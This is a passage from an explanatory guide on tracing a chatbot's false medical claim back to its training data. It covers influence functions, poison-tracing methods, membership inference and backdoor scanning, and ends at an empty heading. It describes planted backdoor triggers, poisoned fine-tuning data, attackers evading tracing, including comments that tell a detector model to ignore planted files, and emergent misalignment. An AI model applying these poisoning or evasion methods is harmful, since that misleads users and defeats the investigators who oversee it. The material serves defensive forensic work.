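Chang and colleagues had already found that influential text often doesn't state the fact. For each of 5,415 facts, they retrieved ten passages from a corpus of 365 million. BM25 found at least one passage stating the fact in 84.5% of cases, while TrackStar did so in 51.5%. Sindlinger and colleagues report that an earlier study by Ruis and colleagues, which used EK-FAC on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, found supporting documents among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

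Gradient similarity can outperform BM25 keyword search. In one of Kachler and colleagues' tests, with 66 queries and a pool of 5,473 texts, gradient similarity ranked 49% of the texts expressing the queried fact in its top 50, compared with 35% for BM25. But that pool was tiny compared with a pretraining corpus, and BM25 remains the better choice for finding pages that state a claim in a large corpus.

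Chang and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of influence functions, because a text can state a fact without changing the model's prediction much. To measure the effect of each retrieved passage, they trained the finished model on it for one more step. TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11 percentage points on average, compared with 0.83 points for BM25's. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90 points, compared with 0.52 points for sentences already labelled as stating the fact.

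The distinction is sound, but the test only partly supports it. An extra training step measures how a passage would change the finished model now, but the investigator needs to know how it changed the model during training. If the model has already learned a page's content, another step on that page may change little, even if the page was the original source of the claim. Retraining without the passages would be a better test, but Chang and colleagues considered it too expensive for an 8-billion-parameter model.

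They also found that TrackStar's top results stated the relevant fact more often as models grew and trained for longer. If this trend continues, the examples that most influence a statement may also support it more often in current models than in the small ones Sindlinger and colleagues tested.

A high score can also reflect the format of a text. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients in eight models. Examples with the same kind of answer, such as a choice of four letters, had a gradient similarity of about 0.4 after correction for noise, even if they tested different skills. The similarity was close to zero when the same questions had different kinds of answers. These were fine-tuning examples, and the comparison left out the Hessian, so the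 result may not carry over fully to web pages or to K-FAC. Still, if the pharmacist's chatbot answered in one short sentence, a harmless list of short drug warnings might outrank a long hoax article simply because of its format.

### Using influence on a false answer

Chang and colleagues also traced 1,592 wrong answers, which is closer to what an investigator would do. TrackStar found passages supporting 28.5% of them, but many of those answers were acceptable alternatives, such as calling Ricky Gervais an actor when the benchmark expected "comedian". For most of the wrong answers, the highly ranked passages matched only part of the statement, which suggested that the model was guessing from partial information. For example, it answered "English" when asked what language the word "Présent" belongs to, and one of the top passages repeated "this entry is only available in English" over and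 over.

The top-ranked pages can therefore offer some evidence about the cause of the velorin answer. If they mostly describe other drug combinations that damage the liver, "liver failure" is more likely to have been a default guess. If most of them warn about velorin and tasocept, the model is more likely to have learned the claim from text. As a control, the investigator should also rank the pages for the invented drug pairs used earlier. If a page ranks highly for every pair, the model probably learned something general about drug warnings from it.

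Reading the top hundred pages is also safer than relying on the first. Xia and colleagues found that, for OLMo 2 13B, the most influential example was more often about expressing confidence than about the question's subject. But when they averaged the scores of the ten examples in each group, the group about the subject had the higher average.

An investigator can accurately describe a top-ranked page as "estimated to be influential" if they name the method and say how many documents it scored, as in "K-FAC ranked this page third out of five million for its estimated support of the statement." Calling the page "the source" of the false statement, or saying it "caused" the statement, would claim too much. If the page also makes the false claim, the report can call it a "candidate source", and there is good reason to include it in a retraining test. If it doesn't, "possible contributing text"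 is more accurate, because the page may only have made liver failure a more likely guess. Neither label indicates the author's intent.

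## Find planted or faulty examples in a fine-tuning set

A fine-tuning set is much easier to investigate than a pretraining corpus. Suppose the company behind the pharmacist's chatbot fine-tuned it on 10,000 questions and answers about medicines, and forty of the answers warn that velorin and tasocept cause liver failure. An investigator can score all 10,000 examples instead of a sample. The company should also know which datasets it used and in what order. If the chatbot started making the claim only after it was trained on the second of three datasets, the investigator can start with that dataset.

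Repeating the training also takes little compute. In *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 10,000 examples in about 24 GPU-hours, and a 1-billion-parameter model in about four. Researchers can therefore plant bad examples in a fine-tuning set, train a model on it and check whether a method finds them. Most of the accuracy figures below come from such tests.

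### Discarding the innocent examples

The approach goes back to *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022), which studied programs that classify images or detect malware. One poisoned example usually has little effect by itself, so the paper's algorithm looks for a group of them. It needs the model, its training data and a single misclassified input with the wrong label the model gave it.

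1. Calculate a gradient for each training example. It shows how the weights in the model's last layer would change if the model had to give every label the same probability, as though it had learned nothing from that example. Examples with similar gradients affect the model in similar ways.
2. Use the gradients to split the examples into two clusters.
3. Make the model forget one cluster. A little more training pushes it towards equal probabilities on that cluster while preserving its answers on the rest. This approximates retraining without the cluster but takes much less computation.
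4. Replay the failure. Discard the cluster if the model is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, that is, if loss without the cluster ≤ loss with all the data.
5. Split the remaining examples and repeat until there is nothing left to split or discard. The examples that remain are the suspects.

In one test, a yellow square in the corner of a picture triggered the wrong label. The average loss on that label was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), because poisoned examples then made up a larger share of the remaining examples. Unlearning the poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91 (0.1%).

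Shan and colleagues tested their tracing method on nine combinations of attack and dataset, covering four image collections and one set of 600,000 software files. Precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, ranged from 98.4% to 99.8%. Recall, the share of poisoned examples that were flagged, ranged from 96.8% to 99.9%. Each trace took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures for a small image collection and had not finished after 15 days on a large one.

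The poisoned examples that the algorithm missed contributed little to the attack. In a face-recognition test with a pair of glasses as the trigger, leaving them out lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples.

### Attackers who expect an investigation

Shan and colleagues also tested the tracing against attackers who knew the training data, the model's design and the tracing algorithm. One attacker altered the poisoned pictures so that their gradients looked more like those of clean pictures. This weakened the attack much faster than it weakened the tracing. When the tracing's precision had fallen to 95.9%, the attack worked only 28% of the time, and it stopped working when the gradients were made any more similar.

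Another attacker added harmless "helper" pictures to fill the gap between the clusters. With 10,000 helpers, the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%, while precision fell only to 94.1%. Splitting the poison into two groups or using two triggers at once did not defeat the algorithm either. The researchers designed these evasions themselves, and a real attacker might find a better one.

The algorithm can also indicate that poisoning was not the cause. An ordinary mistake depends on much of the training data, so forgetting either cluster should affect it. If the algorithm can't discard a cluster in the first round, it reports no poisoning. It produced no false positives in tests on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool an unpoisoned model.

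If the same held for chatbots, the algorithm could help recognise a default guess about liver failure. But Shan and colleagues did not test honest mistakes in the data, which would probably form a cluster as planted answers do.

### Representation gradient tracing

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tracing method for language models, which write answers one token at a time rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels as a classifier does. The method, representation gradient tracing (RepT), uses gradients that show how the model's internal representation of a text should change, instead of the weight gradients that influence functions use.

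RepT first picks one layer of the model, usually the one whose representations differ most from those of the layer before. For each training example, it records two lists of numbers at that layer:

- h, the representation of the question's last token, which summarises what the model has read
- g, the gradient at the answer's first token, which shows how the representation would have to change to make the answer more probable.

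It joins the two lists, does the same for the suspect question and answer, and ranks the training examples by

score = cos([h, g] of the training example, [h, g] of the suspect answer).

RepT stored 14 kilobytes per example and took 22 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, compared with about 20 hours for influence functions. It can also score individual words. When a model answered that the element with atomic number 47 was "Na", RepT highlighted "Na" in the training answers that had caused the error.

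The researchers ran one experiment on backdoors and another on false knowledge, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For the backdoor, they put "TY" at the start of some prompts and an insult in the answers. For false knowledge, they had a language model write answers that called silver "Na", the symbol for sodium, or replaced Canada with Korea.

| | Backdoor | False knowledge |
|---|---|---|
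| Fine-tuning set | 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned | 1,000 examples, 100 of them false |
| How often the models showed the behaviour | 99.2–99.5% | 77.9–87.3% |
| Precision of a random ranking | 5% | 10% |
| RepT, precision in the top 10 | 100% | 90–100% |
| Influence functions, precision in the top 10 | 1–5% | 60–98% |
| RepT, precision in the top 100 | 99.9–100% | 88–98% |
| Influence functions, precision in the top 100 | 3–5% | 28–43% |

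Other gradient methods also did poorly on the backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute this to how closely the poisoned examples resembled the clean ones. The six rival methods did not include a keyword search, which could have found every prompt that began with "TY". RepT would be more useful when the investigator doesn't know which part of the prompt is the trigger.

### Whether the scores reveal intent

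The scores in the two experiments differ, especially for influence functions, but they can't be used to tell planted examples from honest mistakes. The sets differed in size, subject and share of bad examples, and only one had a trigger. The researchers planted the bad examples in both sets. They meant the false answers about silver and Canada to represent errors in ordinary training data, but produced them by systematically replacing one name with another.

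A fault in a company's software could replace "silver" with "Na" in the same hundred answers. The text would be identical, so every gradient and RepT score would be too.

Honest mistakes might still be harder to find in practice because they are usually less uniform. One answer about velorin might contain a translation error, another might be out of date, and a third might confuse two drugs. RepT's tests did not include a mixture like this.

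### Planted code among 80,000 files

Poisoned examples can also be too varied or too well hidden to form a cluster. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned code-completion models on 80,000 clean files from GitHub, plus 20 planted files for most attacks and 140 for one. The planted files taught the models to suggest insecure code, such as a web request that doesn't verify the server's identity.

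An adapted version of the Poison Forensics algorithm missed 17% to 89% of the planted files because it could not separate their gradients from those of clean files. RAGOrigin, which scored almost perfectly at tracing retrieved text, missed 46% to 94%.

Gao and colleagues' own method, CodeTracer, doesn't use gradients:

1. A language model describes the insecure suggestion, including what makes it unsafe and how an attacker might disguise it.
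2. A smaller model compares the suggestion with every function in the training files and keeps the 500 files with the closest matches. Comparing functions instead of whole files stops a short piece of bad code from getting lost in a long file.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 files and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per suggestion. Removing the files it flagged cut the attacks' success rates from 17–89% to 3% or less. To evade detection, the attacker tried padding the bad functions with irrelevant code, and CodeTracer missed 5% of planted files. It missed 2% when the attacker used comments to tell the language model to ignore them.

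However, it also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, which is less than 0.1% of the clean files but more than the number of planted files in most tests. With 20 planted files, only about 22% to 44% of the flagged files were planted, so treating every flag as evidence of an attack would lead an investigator to accuse mostly innocent programmers.

Some of the clean files may well contain the same insecure code, written by programmers who didn't know better or were testing something. If so, CodeTracer correctly identified what the code did. In a larger test with 8 million clean files, CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the planted files. Gao and colleagues give the false-positive rate only as 0.00, which could still mean that it wrongly flagged hundreds of clean files.

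### Why the best method depends on the task

Jiao and colleagues compared attribution methods on several tasks using the same models and data. In one task, they hid between 66 and 97 unsafe answers among 10,000 harmless conversations. In a harder version, they also included about a hundred safe answers to similar questions, such as a polite refusal to help with a crime. In a third task, which was to find the training examples behind a fact, they replaced names in the examples, such as Microsoft with Google, so that a method could not succeed just by matching words.

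The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. For the unsafe answers, the score summarises precision over the whole ranking, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking scores below 0.01. For facts, the score is the share of relevant examples in the top 50.

| Method | Unsafe answers | Unsafe answers with safe look-alikes | Altered facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
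| Cosine similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| LESS, which adjusts gradients for how training scales them | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| BM25 keyword ranking | – | – | 0.313 |
| WildGuard, a classifier for unsafe text | 0.827 | 0.817 | – |

Comparing internal representations was almost perfect until the look-alikes were added, and then it did worse than a text classifier. The ranking of the methods also changed between models. For a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, LESS found the most examples behind the altered facts, with a score of 0.500, while comparing internal representations scored 0.376.

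The representation method is close to RepT without the gradient, so RepT might have a similar weakness. The clean examples in RepT's test were general instructions, few of which an investigator could confuse with a false statement about silver. A real medical dataset would probably contain correct answers about velorin and tasocept, and a method that confused those answers with the false ones would be of little use.

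Keyword ranking did badly on facts mainly because Jiao and colleagues had changed the names. It could do much better for velorin, since the false answer and the examples that caused it would use the same two drug names. An investigator should try several methods and look most closely at the examples that more than one ranks highly.

### Harmful examples that nobody planted

In the experiments so far, the researchers knew which examples were bad because they had chosen them. *Follow the Gradient* studies a problem closer to the one an ordinary company faces. It looks for seemingly harmless examples that weaken a model's safety training, even though no attacker wrote them.

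The paper's method, SimpleLoRIF, compares gradients from only the model's last four transformer blocks and does not use the Hessian. It processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning set, in about an hour on eight GPUs.

The researchers first tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with those of the harmful answers. An insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where chance would be 50%. A keyword search would have found no connection, because the code and the answers had no subject in common.

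They then removed the 20% of Tulu 3 examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The success rate of an automated attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request fell from 48% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. Removing a random 20% lowered none of the rates by more than one percentage point.

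The high-scoring examples therefore did harm as a group, but the group contained almost 188,000 examples, many of which may have been harmless. When the researchers removed 40%, the attack's success rate against Llama rose back to 39%. They also looked for patterns in the removed examples. In one collection of maths problems, Python error messages were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among the others. The researchers call such patterns suggestive and don't claim that error messages make models less safe.

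An investigator tracing one false claim about velorin would be looking for a much smaller group of examples. *Follow the Gradient* shows that searching a million examples is practical, but it does not test whether SimpleLoRIF can find a group as small as forty among them.

### What the tests assume

RepT and CodeTracer were tested on failures that examples in the fine-tuning set had caused. If the chatbot learned the claim about velorin in pretraining, RepT would still return the fine-tuning examples that most resembled the claim. The investigator should therefore check whether the model made the claim before fine-tuning. The invented drug pairs can again serve as a control.

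Most of these methods also depend on the bad examples resembling one another or the false answer. That assumption is reasonable for many attacks, because an attack needs some consistency to teach a model one behaviour. It is less reasonable for scattered mistakes, and for behaviour that arises only from clean and poisoned data together.

The experimenters also chose the share of bad examples, which was 10% for the image backdoors in *Poison Forensics*, 5% and 10% for RepT, and 0.025% in most of CodeTracer's tests. Nobody knows what share is typical of real incidents, or how often a false statement comes from fine-tuning data, so the precision measured in these experiments may not hold for a company's dataset.

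The reports may be dishonest. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft a failure that makes the algorithm blame an innocent data supplier, and Gao and colleagues assume that users report bad suggestions truthfully. Both recommend that a person review the result. Shan and colleagues add that blaming anyone requires reliable records of where the data came from.

The largest gap is that these methods have not been tested on naturally occurring honest mistakes. A useful experiment would take a fine-tuning set with known translation or scanning errors, plant false examples on similar subjects, and measure how often each method found both kinds. Until someone does this, an investigator who finds forty suspicious answers about velorin has good candidates to remove in a retraining test, but no measured error rate for calling them poisoned.

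## Test whether a suspect document was used in training

An investigator often has a suspect document but no access to the training data. For example, the forty pages about velorin and tasocept may still be online, while the chatbot's developer refuses to disclose its corpus. If the corpus were public, the investigator could search it for the document. Otherwise, the investigator can use membership inference, which estimates from the model's behaviour whether the document was used in training.

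Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, built a model to recognise how a classifier's predictions differ between records it trained on and new ones. The classifiers they studied were trained through commercial services from Google and Amazon, on data that included hospital discharge records. Researchers call such tests "attacks" because they can expose private data. A "member" is a document that the model trained on, and a "non-member" is any other document.

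### What the scores compare

Most tests use the probability that the model gives to each token. The simplest score is the loss, averaged over the n tokens of the document:

loss = −(1/n) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Training lowers the loss on the training text, so a low loss is some evidence of membership. But a page full of stock phrases has a low loss even if the model has never seen it. Other scores try to correct for this:

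- Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable K% of tokens. Any model can predict the common words, so training on the page should show most clearly in the rare ones.
- Min-K%++ does the same after adjusting each token's log-probability for the average and spread across all the tokens that could have come next.
- The zlib score divides the loss by the size of the text after compression, because repetitive text compresses well.
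- The reference ratio subtracts the document's average log-probability under a reference model, a second model that did not train on the document.

Suppose a hoax page has ten tokens. Eight are ordinary words with a log-probability of −1 each, and two are the drug names "velorin" and "tasocept", with −6 each. The loss is 2.0. If training on the page raises the drug names to −4 each, the loss falls only to 1.6, while Min-K% with K set to 20 rises from −6 to −4. A reference model that never saw the page would still have a loss of 2.0, so the reference ratio, which is the difference between the two losses, would be 0.4.

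### Why many reported successes were illusory

To measure how well a test works, researchers need some documents that they know were in a model's training data (members) and some that they know were not (non-members). Many have used dates to separate the two. In WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, the members are Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and the non-members are pages from 2023 onwards. For any model trained between those dates, the training data could include only the older pages.

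*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a classifier can tell these pages apart without a language model, using only the words each page contains. The classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Checking only whether a page mentioned a date from 2023 or later identified 52.3%.

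They beat the best published results on all eight datasets they examined. One of these, BookMIA, compares older books with books from 2023 onwards. The word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914 on it, and the best published attack reached 0.880. AUROC here is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Even a gap of one month can matter. Scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released in March, or a term tied to a conference deadline.

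An investigator could make the same mistake with velorin. If the hoax pages date from 2024 and the comparison pages from 2026, the scores may differ only because older text is more like the model's training data.

Attacks do much worse when researchers remove such differences. Because developers shuffle training data, *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) split the data at a checkpoint partway through training, treating the text before it as members and the text after it as non-members. Across six attacks on Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, and no result was significantly above chance.

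In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 attacks on OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters and got somewhat better results. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality, and a word classifier scored 0.50, no better than chance. The best attacks, including the zlib score, had an average AUC of 0.68. The zlib score averaged 0.59 on pretraining data and did much better on curated maths problems. Its AUC rose from 0.63 for the smallest model to 0.70 at 13 billion parameters, but only to 0.72 at 32 billion, so training documents may not be much easier to detect in still larger models. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42.

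### The OLMo 2 twin experiment

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, went further and decided at random which documents a model would train on. They used OLMo 2 1B, for which the Allen Institute for AI has published not only the data but also the checkpoints and the order of training. The institute trained the model on 4 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in a shorter stage called mid-training. The researchers repeated the 50-billion-token stage from the same starting point, with some documents of their own added:

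1. They collected documents, mostly scientific papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer sites of StackExchange.
2. They sorted the documents into 7,814 pairs. Both documents in a pair came from the same source, had a similar length and were about equally hard for the model to predict beforehand.
3. For each pair, a coin flip decided which document to insert and which to hold out.
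4. They trained the model on the official data in the official order, except that the inserted documents replaced 0.135% of the tokens.
5. They compared the result with the institute's own run, which had used the same data everywhere else.

The institute's run serves as the counterfactual model, which is the same model trained in the same way but without the suspect data. A real investigator would almost never have such a model.

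The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the model saw the inserted document once. The researchers had searched all 8.3 tebibytes of the model's official training data and excluded documents that shared a passage of 40 words or more with it.

After one exposure, the log-probability of an inserted document rose by an average of 0.0221 nats per token more than that of its held-out partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more in 85.4% of pairs. But the difference varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.0309), so the scores of inserted and held-out documents overlapped heavily.

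| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores) | 0.566 | 1.6% |
| The published checkpoint from before the stage | 0.603 | 1.3% |
| A run with the official data in a different order | 0.745 | 3.7% |
| The exact counterfactual | 0.767 | 3.8% |

Rows with a reference model use the reference ratio. Without a reference model, the tests stayed close to chance, with loss scoring 0.519 and Min-K% scoring 0.527. These tests mostly measure how predictable a document is, and the matching had removed differences in predictability. OLMo-Detect did not match documents on difficulty, which may partly explain its higher scores.

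To accuse someone over a single document, an investigator needs a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, even the exact counterfactual missed more than 96% of the documents used in training. The AUC of 0.767 does not reflect this weakness because it averages over every threshold, including ones that would wrongly flag half of the documents not used in training.

A reference model doesn't need to be perfect. In the third row of the table, a model trained on the same data in a different order kept 92% of the counterfactual's advantage over chance. But the velorin investigator couldn't train such a model without the data, which the developer refuses to disclose. An earlier checkpoint is a more realistic option if the developer has published one, but it helped much less.

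Using many reference models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and typically used 128 as references for each attack. Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC stayed below 0.7. In one test, half of the candidate documents had been used in training, but 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring documents had not. Changing the random seed used in training could change the verdict on many documents.

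### What a flagged document is worth

When few of the screened documents were in the training data, most flags may be false. Suppose an investigator screens 100,000 documents, of which 200 (0.2%) were in the training data. With the exact counterfactual, the test would flag about 8 of those 200. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also flag 998 of the other 99,800. About 8 of the 1,006 flagged documents, or fewer than one in 100, would have been in the training data.

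At a base rate of 5%, 17% of flagged documents would have been in the training data, and at 50%, 79% would have been. The 0.2% figure is close to the share of training positions that Banaei and colleagues replaced and is not an estimate for real cases. An investigator with one suspect page may have good reason to assume a much higher base rate, for instance if web crawlers often visit the site.

A negative result is even weaker evidence, so the developer could not use it to show that the page was absent from the training data. If the chance that the page was in the data was 50% before the test, a negative result lowers it only to about 49%, because the test misses nearly all documents that were in the data.

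### What improves detection

Repetition in the training data improves detection most. Banaei and colleagues inserted some arXiv papers several times, and the average effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 6% of papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% at four copies and 79% at eight. These figures are rough, because each repeated group had only about 100 pairs and one or two documents set the threshold. Even at eight copies, only 13% of flagged papers would have been in the training data if 0.2% of all tested papers were, compared with 81% if 5% were.

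Forty copies of one hoax page should therefore be much easier to detect than a single copy, unless the developer removed duplicates before training. The experiment did not test forty pages that make the same claim in different words.

Setting a separate threshold for each kind of document also helps. Held-out arXiv papers had the highest scores among the non-members, so a single threshold was too strict for everything else. With one threshold per group, the test caught 16.5% of members overall, including 52.0% of StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. Also dividing each document's ratio by an estimate of its random variation from token to token raised the total to 31.4%. But these gains depend on a close reference model. With the published checkpoint as the reference, separate thresholds caught only 2.8% of members.

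The investigator should test a long passage in the same form as the training text. For arXiv papers, the AUC was 0.587 when the researchers scored only the first 16 tokens and 0.726 when they scored 4,096, but scoring the rest of the paper added almost nothing. The sentence "velorin with tasocept causes liver failure" would therefore be far too short. When the model had trained on a paper's LaTeX source, text extracted from the PDF showed only about 35% of the effect, so an investigator should test the page as a crawler would have saved it.

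Later training weakens the evidence but doesn't erase it. Documents from the first 4,000 of the stage's 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. But they started with a much larger effect than documents inserted late, when each update changed the model less, so early and late documents ended up about equally detectable. After both models went through the full process that turns OLMo 2 into a chatbot, the average effect kept 89% of its size, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697. An investigator can therefore test a finished chatbot, but with somewhat less power.

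### Testing a whole collection

Testing whether a model was trained on a set of documents is much easier than testing for a single document, because random variation averages out over the set. *Excess Separability* (2026) credits this approach, known as dataset inference, to Maini and colleagues, and describes the presence of individual documents in the training data as close to undetectable.

Banaei and colleagues calculated how many matched pairs such a test needs. If d is the average difference between partners divided by its standard deviation, the number is about

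n = ((1.645 + 0.842)/d)².

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting real use. With the exact counterfactual, d is 0.71, so the test needs 13 pairs. It needs 14 with the run on reordered data and 87 with the published checkpoint.

Even with forty hoax pages and a good reference model, the investigator would need a close match for each page that was certainly not in the training data. Ordinary medical pages would not work, because training also changes how well a model predicts documents it was not trained on.

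In the twin experiment, held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, more than the 0.0232 that insertion itself added for full arXiv papers. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, and training on them had probably made similar papers easier to predict. Held-out Wikipedia pages gained 0.0107 and StackExchange posts 0.0066. This shift cancels out on average within a pair, but with poorly chosen controls it can look like proof that a document was in the training data. When the researchers compared 13 arXiv papers that the model had never trained on with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time, and using a larger collection would not correct this error.

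A chatbot trained on news reports about the velorin hoax, but not on the hoax pages, could likewise predict those pages unusually well. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such attacks often flag documents that closely resemble one used in training. They described how a company accused in court of using someone's data could therefore discredit the investigator by showing that the same test flags such look-alikes.

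### Evidence that could stand up to challenge

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) that no one can establish the false-positive rate of membership inference tests for a commercial model. That would require training the same model many times without the suspect document, and outsiders lack the data and computing power.

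Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts does not solve this, because publication changes what other people write. In their example, J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random and could equally well have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign the published name a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews, fan pages and Wikipedia articles. With bixonimania, a model might likewise learn the name from news coverage and then recognise the preprints without having trained on them.

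The paper accepts three kinds of evidence:

- A canary is a random string that the owner hides in a document before publishing it. Suppose a news site adds a random nine-digit number to an article. If the model's loss on that number is among the lowest 1% for all nine-digit numbers, the chance of this happening without training on it is at most 1%.
- A watermark is a faint statistical preference for certain words, which the owner adds to the text and later looks for in the model's output.
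- Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage, for example 50 tokens, from a short prompt that doesn't contain it.

Whoever wrote the velorin hoax had no reason to add a canary or a watermark, so the investigator would have to rely on extraction. Extracting the passage would be strong evidence that the model had trained on it, perhaps from a copy on another site, but failing to extract it would be little evidence that the model had not. Hayes and colleagues could not extract any of the 713 members among their highest-scoring documents, and estimated that a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts.

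### Newer attacks

Researchers continue to publish attacks with higher scores, but many of their benchmarks still separate members from non-members by date. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, adjust the loss for the model's uncertainty about the next token:

score = loss − λ × entropy.

A low loss is stronger evidence when the model had many plausible tokens to choose from, and λ sets the size of the correction. The method raised the average AUC by up to 3.5% and the share of members caught at a 5% false-positive rate by up to 5.1%. However, the two main benchmarks, WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, both use dates to separate members from non-members.

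*Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) presents SimMIA, which needs only the text a chatbot returns. SimMIA gives the model the start of a document, samples the next word several times, and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the real word. It repeats this throughout the document, and also checks how the results change when unrelated non-member text comes first. This would suit the velorin case, where the investigator may not have token probabilities. But on WikiMIA, SimMIA identified only 15% to 17% of members at a 5% false-positive rate, far fewer than the word classifier, which did not query a model. Yi and Li also built a benchmark for newer chatbots, but it has the same weakness as WikiMIA because it compares Wikipedia events from 2015 and 2016 with events from 2025.

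Active reconstruction changes the model during the test, so it requires the weights. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, start from the idea that further training can bring out traces of a document that ordinary questioning misses:

1. Give the model the beginning of each candidate document and sample several continuations.
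2. Compare each continuation with a pool that contains the document's real ending and some endings from other documents.
3. Use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that closely match any ending in the pool.
4. After training, sample again and measure how much of the real ending the model reconstructs.

The decoy endings limit how much the test itself teaches the model about the document. The stronger version of the method scored an AUC of 0.784 on BookMIA, against 0.596 for Min-K%++, but the word classifier had reached 0.914 on that benchmark. The stronger version scored 0.924 on arXiv papers with Olmo 3, but the non-members were all newer than the members. On a harder variant of WikiMIA, which reduces date differences by comparing versions of the same articles, it scored 0.606, against 0.506 for Min-K%++.

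That last result suggests active reconstruction recovers some extra information. But Yin and colleagues report AUC, not the share of members detected at a low false-positive rate, so their results don't show whether the method could support an accusation about one document. Running the method on the twin experiment's randomly assigned pairs would be a much better test.

### Why membership proves neither cause nor intent

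Even if the investigator proved that the chatbot had trained on one of the hoax pages, that page might not have contributed to the false answer, because liver failure could have been the model's default guess. In the twin experiment, one exposure made each token only about 2% more probable on average. That would raise the probability of "liver" from 40% to about 41%, although the effect on a particular word could be much larger or smaller.

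Hayes and colleagues also found no link between how confidently their test identified a document and how easily the model would reproduce it. A high membership score therefore can't replace a retraining test for measuring how much the page influenced the answer. The page could also have contributed without being in the training data, if the developer trained on another site that repeated its claim.

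The test also can't show why someone wrote the page. An honest mistake and a hoax with the same wording would get identical membership scores. The same is true of the gradient scores for fine-tuning examples.

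## Scan the model for a hidden trigger

Suppose the chatbot correctly tells most users that velorin and tasocept have no known interaction, but warns of liver failure whenever a question contains "ward formulary". A false answer that appears only with certain words is the main reason to scan a model for a backdoor. The trigger could also be a topic, such as the care of elderly patients.

A clean scan does not rule out poisoned data, because someone can plant a falsehood without a trigger. If the chatbot learned from the forty hoax pages to give everyone the same warning, there would be no trigger for the scan to find.

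### Start with the prompt from the incident

Most scanners are designed for an auditor who has a suspect model but no example of it misbehaving. An investigator who saved the pharmacist's prompt is better off, because the prompt probably contains the trigger, if there is one. The investigator can keep the question about velorin, delete half of the remaining text and ask again 20 times. If the warning still appears, the trigger is probably in the half that was kept. If it disappears, the investigator tries the other half. Seven rounds narrow 400 words to about three. If neither half produces the warning alone, the trigger may consist of words that are far apart, and deleting one sentence at a time works better.

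The investigator then tests the candidate trigger by swapping it for a similar phrase. If "ward formulary" produces the warning and "ward handbook" does not, the answer depends on the exact wording. But some words change an answer for good reason, as when a question mentions cirrhosis and the chatbot becomes more cautious about the liver.

A scanner is useful when nobody saved the prompt, or when the investigator suspects the model has other triggers. Nearly all scanners need access to the model's weights.

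### How many documents a backdoor needs

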